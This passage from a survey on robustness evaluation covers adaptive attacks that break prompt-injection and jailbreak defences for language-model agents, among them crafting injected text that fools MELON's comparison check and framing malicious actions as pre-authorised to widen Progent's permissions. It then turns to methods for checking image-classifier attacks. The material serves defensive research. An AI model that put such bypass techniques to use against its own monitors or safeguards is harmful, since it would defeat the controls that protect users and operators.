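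Nasr and colleagues tested the jailbreak defences on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. They tested most of the other defences on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles email, calendars, travel and chat messages. Some of the text the agent reads contains injected instructions. Each success rate in the table is the share of test cases in which the attack eventually worked.

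| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Search | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an instruction optimised to block known jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning; gradient | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
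| StruQ | Trains the model against injected instructions | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains an agent's model against injected instructions | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier screens the text | Search | 90% or slightly more for each |
| PIGuard | A separate classifier screens the text | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret word after reading the text | Reinforcement learning | bypassed in every case |
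| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 95% |

Tests of MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the untrusted text must have prompted it, and MELON raises an alarm. A search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence. When the search was given MELON's paper and code, it soon found texts that triggered the malicious action during the user's real task but looked harmless in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

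The contrast between attacks is starkest for the two simplest defences, Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues measured success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's own fixed attack, and more than 95% against both defences with the search attack. Their full results, in the table below, are less uniform. Each cell gives the fixed attack's success rate, followed by the search attack's.

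| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 21%, 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35%, 100% | 28%, 99% | 25%, 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5%, 96% | 1%, 99% | 4%, 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0%, 75% | 0%, 47% | 0%, 69% |

The 1% comes from using Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model its developers had already trained to resist the fixed attack. Without Spotlighting, that attack succeeded against the model only 5% of the time. On two of the other models, it still worked at least a fifth of the time with either defence in place. The defences therefore added little protection even against this easy test, and almost none against the search.

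GPT-5 Mini is the exception, because Spotlighting appears to protect it. The search succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and in 47% with Spotlighting. However, each figure comes from a single search per case, and Nasr and colleagues say that results vary a lot between searches. They believe that a larger budget would break this model too, but they have not shown it. A fixed attack had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini in all three columns, which illustrates how little such an attack can reveal.

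Some of the screening classifiers gave modest protection and greatly reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without any defence and 39% with PIGuard, the most resistant of the four classifiers. It also completed 39% with Protect AI, which stopped only a tenth of the attacks.

Automatic scoring was sometimes wrong. In the attack on StruQ, the reinforcement-learning program got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, human judges had to settle appeals where the automatic check had failed.

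Human contestants and the search program attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, whereas the program succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them might work on a scenario that the program tried once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the program beat the other two. These results support Rando and colleagues' view that skilled people find attacks that programs miss, but the best of those three contestants beat the program by only six percentage points.

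### Eight defences of agents

A team that shared no members with Nasr's had reached a similar result seven months earlier. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two agents built from small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Three detect suspicious text, four change the agent's input (for example by rewording the text or repeating the user's request), and one retrains the model. Two of the eight did not apply to the Llama agent, which left 14 combinations of defence and agent. On 100 test cases, adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against each one.

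Zhan and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker and relied on gradients. They appended a string of tokens *S* to the malicious instruction *a* and optimised it with GCG, so that the agent's reply would begin by calling the attacker's chosen tool. For defences with a detector, they added a second aim:

$$
L(S)=-\alpha\log P_{\text{agent}}(\text{tool call}\mid u,\,a\oplus S)-(1-\alpha)\log P_{\text{detector}}(\text{harmless}\mid a\oplus S)
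$$

Here *u* is the user's request, ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and α sets the balance between the two aims. Attacks on image detectors use the same weighted loss, with the same risk of choosing a poor weight. Where the agent and the detector split text into tokens differently, the researchers could not add the two terms, so they alternated between them, working on one at each step. One detector caught 61% of the ordinary attacks, but 1% of the optimised ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

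The researchers had to change the attack in a different way for each of the other defences. GCG's strings tend to be gibberish, which a filter for improbable text catches easily, so the researchers switched to a method that produces readable text. For the defence that rewords the input, they optimised one string to control the agent and a second to make the rewording model reproduce the first.

Plain attacks, without an optimised string, succeeded against the undefended Llama agent only 9% of the time, while optimised attacks succeeded against an agent with a defence more than 50% of the time. The increase therefore reflects both the power of the new attack and the weakness of the defence. Nasr and colleagues' table lets readers separate the two, because it also gives the search's success rate against undefended models.

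The two studies are more convincing together than either is alone. Both teams broke the Protect AI detector, one using gradients on small open models and the other using query-based search on much larger ones. A flaw in one team's attack code could hardly explain both results.

### Why the number of attempts must be stated

An attack success rate can mean the share of single attempts that work or the share of cases in which some attempt works. The two can differ enormously. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

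$$
1-(1-p)^k
$$

If each attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker has a 38% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A defence that stops 95.3% of attempts would therefore almost certainly fail against a persistent attacker.

The 4.7% is the measured single-attempt rate for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate was 33.6% after 10 attempts and 63.0% after 100, well short of 99%.

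The main reason is probably that some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, whereas the formula assumes the same 4.7% success rate in all of them. If attempts succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average for a single attempt would still be 4.7%. But applying the formula to each group separately would give 34% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit about as well, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. Attempts also resemble one another, so an attacker whose first text fails will often fail with a slight variation of it.

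Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanied the model in July 2026, gives newer figures of both kinds. The table compares the measured rates with the rates the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. The first three rows are from tests on Gray Swan's material, and the last two are from a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
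|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40) |

In the last row, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all of them in 13 of the 40 scenarios. An attacker with 200 tries got through in a third of the scenarios, although the overall success rate of 0.56% would on its own suggest that the model was almost immune. The other 27 scenarios may not be safe either, because even after 200 failures in a row, the true success rate for similar attempts could still be as high as about 1.5%.

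An attack's success rate depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt. After 200 attempts, it was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared four large developers and found that only Anthropic published success rates by number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, while Google and Meta gave no such breakdown.

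Repeated attempts can also work better than the formula predicts if the attacker learns from each failure. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let one language model attack another for 15 rounds in 21 scenarios. Between 0 and 1% of attacks succeeded in the first round, and between 8.3% and 19.0% succeeded over all 15 rounds. Repetition could explain much of that rise, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 14% chance of at least one success. One attempt is therefore too few for a test, but these totals alone don't show how much the attacker gained by adapting.

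The newest results are much better than those of 2025. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier (2026) is more guarded in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He takes it as known that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case", but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

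Anthropic's test methods support Schneier's caution, because neither test used an attack designed for Opus 5. The 2.0% comes from a demanding but static test of 1,130 attack texts that people had written against other models. The coding test used an automated attacker that its makers had optimised on earlier models and then transferred to Opus 5. Anthropic was still setting up the public bounty in which people would attack Opus 5 directly. Willison (2026) similarly wrote that 6,000 failed attempts to hijack an assistant gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

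### Limiting what an agent can do

All twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study try to detect malicious text or make a model ignore it. A different approach is to limit the damage when the model is fooled, as it sometimes will be, by having a program outside the model check each action before the agent carries it out. If the user asked for a summary of today's email, for instance, the program lets the agent read messages but not send any, no matter what it reads in them.

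Nasr and colleagues left out a group of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent sets its plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, the attack could not have succeeded because the injected text came too late to add a step to the plan. They point out that these defences suit only some tasks. If the user says "read this email and do what it asks", the plan has to depend on the email.

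*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of these systems. Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions, reportedly cut the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL reportedly allowed no successful injections within its threat model. It completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. But Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of this evidence comes from fixed attacks, as it did for the defences that Nasr's team broke. Progent's developers had tried some adaptive attacks, which succeeded about 0.5 to 4.2% of the time.

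Fooling the model is not enough to beat such a defence, so the test needs different attacks. Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol in which the attacker knows the permission rules and tries four routes: optimising text against the deployed system, disguising where a piece of data came from, persuading the user to approve a harmful action, and leaking information through side effects of permitted actions. The CaMeL paper had already demonstrated the last route on CaMeL itself. The tester records the attack success rate, the share of user tasks completed, how much computation the defence adds, and how often the system asks for approval, because a user who has to approve everything soon stops reading the requests.

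They then ran a first test on Progent, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Progent uses a language model to write the agent's permissions, and that model can widen them as the agent works. The adaptive attack targeted the permission-writing model by presenting the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised. On average over three simulated applications, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%.

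This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. The adaptive attack was one handwritten template with no optimisation, so it covered little of the protocol. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the permission model also made the agent less likely to obey, in which case the attack failed for reasons unrelated to the defence. In one of the three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the average depends on the other two. The agent also completed fewer of the user's tasks (27.1% compared with 45.2%), and an agent that does less will carry out fewer malicious instructions. Results varied little between three runs, but the runs repeated the same few tasks, so this consistency may not hold for other tasks. The researchers, who work for a company that builds defences of this type, acknowledge most of these limits and describe the work as preliminary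 and not peer-reviewed.

There is still good reason to expect these defences to hold up better, because a fixed rule against sending email does not become weaker when someone rephrases a request 800 times. An attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, or a mistake in the rules. But the rules don't cover what the agent says, so injected text can make it give its user a false summary without breaking them.

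### Whether an unlimited attacker is realistic

Nasr and colleagues placed no deliberate limit on the attacker's computing power. One objection is that real attackers have limits. Anthropic raises a similar point in the Opus 5 system card, where it describes its own adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. An attacker in such a test can practise on the exact scenario and try many times, while a real one usually doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with every attempt.

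Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that a defence can be secure because an attack would take too much computation, as in cryptography, where the amount needed is beyond any existing technology. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in that sense.

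Their own data weaken the objection further, because successful searches usually needed too few queries to be expensive for most attackers. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. With Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 14.

The objection is stronger when it concerns information. The search received the target's output after every attempt and, for the screening classifiers, the confidence score, whereas someone who plants text on a web page may never learn why it failed. The success rate at a realistic number of attempts, with realistic feedback, is therefore useful to a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. But it can't show that the defence holds against every attacker within the threat model, because some attackers can buy the same product, practise on their own copy and attack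 only when they have a text that works. As Anthropic notes, one such text on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

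## Telling a strong defence from a failed attack

Narisetty and colleagues couldn't tell whether Progent had stopped their adaptive attack or the attack was too weak. The same uncertainty applies to every failed attack. For image classifiers, researchers have found several ways to resolve it at least partly, mostly by testing the attack instead of the defence.

### Warning signs in the results

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues list several in their 2019 guide, and a reader can often spot them without running any code.

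If there is no limit on the changes, a successful attack has to reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can replace the dog with a truck. The ballot classifier kept 16% accuracy when the attacker could set every pixel to any value, so the attack was flawed. A limit of 128 steps per colour value also allows a useful check. The attacker can then turn every photograph into the same plain grey picture, so the classifier must give one answer for all of them, which is right for only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy above 10% at that limit therefore means that the attack has missed something.

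Raising the limit on how much an attacker can change an input should never increase a defence's accuracy. Every change allowed at a limit of 4 is also allowed at a limit of 8, so if accuracy rises with the limit, the attack has missed changes that work. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to plot accuracy against the limit and extend the curve until accuracy reaches zero. The plot shows both whether accuracy ever rises and whether the attack succeeds on every input once the limit is large enough.

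Researchers need to check how the number of steps affects an attack's success. An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and if it doesn't, its steps may be too large. Doubling the number of steps should then make no difference. If it does, the attack stopped too early. With a limit of 8/255, attacks that use gradients generally finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but attacks on some defences have needed a million. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

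A curve that levels off can still be misleading, because an attack also stops improving when it gets stuck. Croce and Hein found that the loss under PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early, below the loss a better attack reaches. They concluded that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and can also use gradients. If a black-box attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading, and the defence may be masking them. The same applies if photographs altered to fool a different network fool the defended model more often than a direct attack does. It is less informative if the black-box attack does worse, since a defence can stop both kinds of attack without being robust. In 2019, randomness in the defence was the most common reason black-box attacks failed.

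Random search is the crudest attack, so it should never find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred photographs. The search starts far from the original photograph and moves closer each time it succeeds. They also suggest removing parts of the defence and testing what remains. Developers often add components only to repair the side effects of others. If the network still looks robust with only those repairs in place, the repairs are probably interfering with the attack.

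### Scoring each input by its worst result

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on 100 photographs that the network classifies correctly. Attack A fools it on photographs 1 to 40 and attack B on photographs 31 to 60. Reported separately, the attacks give 60% and 70% robust accuracy. But the network withstands both attacks only on photographs 61 to 100, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. In symbols, with *n* photographs and *a*(*x*) the altered version that attack *a* produces,

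$$
\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}}_{40\%}\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{f(a(x))=y\}}_{60\%}
$$

The left side is the worst-case score from the first section, and the right side is the score for the attack with the best average. Carlini and colleagues say the two are often very close in practice.

Results for each photograph can also reveal warning signs that averages hide. Suppose attack A uses gradients and attack B only queries the network. A does better on average, as it should, but B succeeds on photographs 41 to 60, where A found nothing. The gradient attack therefore missed at least 20 adversarial examples, and the tester should examine those photographs to find out why.

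Scoring this way also prevents a misleading comparison between defences. If one defence does better against attack A and another against attack B, an author can claim that each has its strengths. But a real attacker would use whichever attack works on each photograph, so only the combined figures show which defence is stronger.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench's flag

AutoAttack applies this scoring automatically. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the photographs that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein built it so that nobody has to choose any settings.

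Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD, a modified PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit, large enough to cross the whole allowed range at once. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also does so if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

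One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

$$
\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\,\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}
$$

Here *z*₍₁₎ and *z*₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest class scores. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5, so a defence can't weaken the attack by rescaling its scores, as it can with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

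The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that leads to a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model up to 5,000 times and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

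RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings but restricts which models may enter. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, that make random choices, or that run an optimisation on each photograph. They know of no standard attack that works reliably on such models. These rules keep out many of the defences that later failed, including random resizing and all nine of the test-time defences from 2022. A place on the leaderboard is therefore better evidence of a model's robustness than an AutoAttack score alone.

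These rules still miss some masked gradients. A k-winners-take-all network by Xiao and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Square Attack, which ran after the gradient-based attacks, accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Croce and colleagues recognised this warning sign and ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, which cut accuracy to 7.40%.

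After this case they added a flag to AutoAttack that warns the user when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2% below what the gradient attacks reached. In the invented example, it would report a drop of 20 points. In 2021, the network by Xiao and colleagues was the only flagged entry on the board. But the flag depends on Square Attack finding adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed, so it can't detect a defence that defeats both kinds of attack.

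Even when AutoAttack raises no flag, its figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested nearly 50 defended models and reported lower robust accuracy for every one than existing methods had, using about a tenth of the steps. Their attack learns which starting points have worked against a particular model and stops early on photographs that look hard to break. This saves computing time, but the attack then counts some photographs as robust after only a brief search.

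### Six indicators of a failing attack

A model's final accuracy shows whether an attack worked, but not what went wrong if it failed. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) therefore proposed six measurements of how an attack behaves while it runs.

| Indicator | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it |
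| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes to the photograph change the loss by 10% or more on average |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a different, harmless photograph |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The altered photograph fools a stand-in model but not the real defence |
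| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes |

For the second indicator, the tester draws 100 random points very close to the photograph. With *L*₀ the loss at the photograph and *L*₁ to *L*₁₀₀ the losses at those points, the measure is

$$
V(x)=\min\left(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\;1\right)
$$

It averaged 0.41 for a k-winners-take-all network and 0.0006 for an adversarially trained one. The fourth indicator tracks the best loss found so far. If that loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over a whole run, and from 1.2 to 1.0 in the last ten steps, those steps brought 0.2 of the total 4.0, or 5%. The indicator fires, and the tester should allow more steps. (In this method, a lower loss is better for the attacker.)

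The tester checks the first two indicators on a few photographs before running the attack, because attacking thousands of photographs with useless gradients would be pointless. The tester checks the next three after the run, and uses the last for attacks that still fail without an obvious reason. Most of the remedies, such as averaging over randomness, appear in the earlier section on designing attacks. Some remedies need human judgement.

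Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success error in the PGD code of four widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last photograph the attack produced, even if an earlier one had fooled the network. A repeat of the original test of k-winners-take-all gave 67% robust accuracy, but the error occurred on 23% of the photographs. Returning the best photograph instead of the last would by itself have lowered robust accuracy to about 44%.

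The researchers tested the indicators on seven defences. Others had already shown that the evaluations of six were wrong. The seventh, deep neural rejection, adds an extra class for suspicious inputs, and nobody had reported a problem with it. Several of the paper's researchers had proposed this defence, so they were also checking their own work. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images per defence, and the two middle columns show the results for Auto-PGD with each of its two losses.

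| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack | Main indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (trains a network on another's outputs) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
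| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| Several networks trained to disagree | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| Detector based on two tests (one test only) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| JPEG compression, with a layer that distorts the scores | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure |
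| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

At least one indicator fired for each of the seven faulty evaluations. Auto-PGD also did well against four of the seven defences, where at least one of its two versions cut robust accuracy to 3% or less. Which version worked varied, which is a good reason to run both. Against the other three, both versions left robust accuracy at 12% or more. RobustBench's rules would exclude two of those three, and the third is the kind of network that RobustBench's flag detected.

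There are six indicators because any one of them can miss a fault. Under the original attack on defensive distillation, the loss never moved, so the last ten steps brought no improvement and the fourth indicator did not trigger, just as it would not for an attack that had finished properly. The zero gradients revealed the fault instead. The repaired attack on k-winners-take-all left 9% accuracy and still triggered two indicators, which correctly suggested that a better attack existed.

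There is much less evidence on false alarms. Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on two sound evaluations of image classifiers, and none fired. One network had no defence, so the attack always succeeded. Only the other, an adversarially trained network with 48% accuracy, shows that the indicators can avoid firing when an attack fails because the defence is strong. The researchers also set the thresholds using the same models, although for unstable predictions any threshold between 10% and 30% would have worked.

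Pintor and colleagues then applied Auto-PGD to six more recent defences, five of them available through RobustBench. Only one indicator, unconstrained failure, fired, and it fired for all six. The unlimited attack failed on two to five of the ten photographs tested for five of the defences, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable. An unlimited attack that fails does have a fault, but this doesn't show how far the accuracy measured at 8/255 is from the true accuracy, because an attack can get stuck far from the original photograph and still search well close to it. The result is a reason to try other losses on these models, but it isn't evidence that they are weak.

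### Planting adversarial examples for the attack to find

All these checks detect symptoms of a failed attack. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly on a problem with a known solution. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists for each photograph, and run the defence author's own attack on the altered network. If the attack can't find those examples, its failure against the original defence is very little evidence that the defence is strong.

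For each photograph, the tester goes through these steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies well inside the limit, and others that lie exactly at the limit.
2. Run all the copies through the network up to, but not including, its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, answering "inside" for the original and the nearby copies and "edge" for the others.
4. Check that the new layer gets every copy right, and skip the photograph if it doesn't.
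5. Run the author's attack on the new network, starting from the original photograph.

The network classifies the original as "inside" and every copy at the limit as "edge". Each of these copies is an allowed change, so the attack only has to find one of them, or any other point classified as "edge". The tester leaves most of the defence unchanged, including whatever makes its gradients hard to use. The tester also rescales the new layer so that its scores cover the same range as the old ones, because the size of the scores alone can defeat an attack.

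The attack's score is the share of photographs on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack does, the problem was too easy and passing the test proves little. Even a good attack will fail if the problem is too hard, so they advise testers to start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time, then compare the attack with random changes. If the attack doesn't get a near-perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

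Detectors need two versions of the test. In the normal version, the planted examples are images the detector accepts. But a detector built for the original task may reject almost nothing in the test's new task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

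Zimmermann and colleagues tested the evaluations of thirteen published defences by planting examples that the attacks should have found, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two after the test. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues. The attack used to evaluate it found a planted example for only 4% of the photographs, because the averages inside one component kept changing during the attack. With those averages held constant and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack found all the planted examples, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues, which had originally been evaluated with an attack that ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

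The two faulty evaluations that passed show what the test can miss. One used a sound attack wrongly. It moved each photograph away from the network's own answer instead of the correct label, so if the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The altered network in the test classifies every original photograph correctly, so its answer matches the correct label and the error has no effect. In the other evaluation, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the problem was too easy. The researchers could not make it harder, though they think more copies inside the limit might have helped.

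An attack can also fail the test and still break the real defence, as four of the improved attacks did. One of them broke the honeypot defence, but its imperfect score suggests that a stronger attack exists. For another defence, the scores agreed well with the attacks' real strength. Three attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the researchers made the planted examples harder to find, the two weaker attacks found fewer of them, while the strongest, FAB, still found them all.

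All thirteen defences turned out to be weaker than their authors had claimed, so the study can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a strong defence. The researchers also adapted the test to each defence. It is easiest to apply when the network's last layer only computes weighted sums of its inputs, and researchers with unusual designs have to build their own version.

### Crediting a defence with refusals it did not cause

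Even when the attack is sound, the scoring can make a defence look better than it is. Developers of language-model systems often put a guard, a classifier that blocks harmful requests, in front of the model. The model has also learned to refuse some of these requests itself, so a test that counts every refusal as a success for the guard overstates the guard's effect. Mixup inference was similarly credited with robustness that the underlying network already had.

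Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the guard's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When the guard blocks a request, the user gets a fixed message and the model never sees the request. The researchers counted those messages by exact match and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining answers. The table shows the results per 100 harmful requests for a guard that reads only text, placed in front of two open models.

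| What the guard read | Refusals by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request itself in an image | 0 | all | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41 to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about the first two cases. The third can arise only in a test, because a deployed guard receives only the disguised request. A test program stores both the original and the disguised version, and the error occurs when it passes the original to the guard. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other test programs and found that some of the code made this mistake easy, but they found no published results inflated by it.

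The total number of refusals can hide such differences. When the requests were in images, a model with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100, and the same model with a guard that also reads images refused all 100. The text-only guard blocked none of the requests, while the guard that reads images blocked 99.

A guard's share of the refusals can overstate its benefit, because it might block requests the model would have refused anyway. To measure the benefit, the tester has to run the same attack without the guard. In one of the four combinations of model and disguise, the guard blocked 28 requests and lowered the attack's success rate by 9 points, from 57% to 48%. When the guard read the plain request, the success rate fell to 1%, which made the improvement look about six times as large.

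Testing with the wrong text can also inflate results in a less obvious way. ECSO is a defence that asks the model to check its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, to write a new one with a caption in place of the image. In one test, ECSO seemed to cut the attack's success rate by 63 points when its internal steps received the plain request. When they received the text an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points, which could be chance. In further tests on two open models, most of the effect came from the step that writes the new answer, although Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the plain request would help the harm check. At that step the model was answering the plain request, so the test didn't measure its response to the attack.

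A tester also has to count refusals of harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything gets a perfect safety score. Among the Gemini models in the study, the set-up with the best safety result refused 74 to 100% of harmless requests. The shares in the table come from one guard and two small models, so they may not apply to other systems, but the counting method does. It takes almost no extra work because it uses answers the tester has already collected.

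### Why passing every check is not proof

Each of these checks tests for a known kind of failure. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which find known faults but don't show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues call the items on their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest known defences, including Mądry's adversarial training, don't satisfy them all.

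A defence can pass these checks and still have no robustness. For example, an adversarially trained network could be modified to give a wrong answer whenever the first 60 colour values of a photograph are all even. An attacker can always make them even by changing each by at most one step, so the robust accuracy would be zero. But a random change would do this with a probability of about one in a billion billion, and the gradients would contain no trace of the modification. Anyone who read the code would see the weakness at once, but AutoAttack would report the accuracy of the original network, the indicators would behave as they did for that network, and an attack could still find every planted example.

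Real defences rarely contain anything so blatant, but authors can produce a similar result by accident. If they keep adjusting a defence until AutoAttack does badly and no indicator fires, the final design may merely avoid those checks. For this reason, Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to attack the models on RobustBench. Reviewers who rely on checklists face a related problem, which the section on reporting discusses.

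Agreement between many different attacks is better evidence of a strong defence than passing a set of checks. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, the best attack on the RobustBench board in 2021 beat the second-best by only 0.03 percentage points, and the second-best beat the third by 0.04. Researchers had been trying new attacks on this network for years, so a large undiscovered weakness seems unlikely, although nobody has ruled it out. Agreement between similar attacks is much weaker evidence. Against defensive distillation, both the original attack and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 95% or more, because vanishing gradients stopped both.

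## Having outsiders and AI agents attack the defence

Most of the attacks on Mądry's network came after its publication. Researchers with a new defence can get some of that scrutiny earlier by asking people or AI agents with no stake in the result to try to break it before the paper goes out. Two groups in the 2018 batch had talked themselves out of an attack that an outsider, who hadn't spent months on the work, might have tried.

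### How much an outsider's failure is worth

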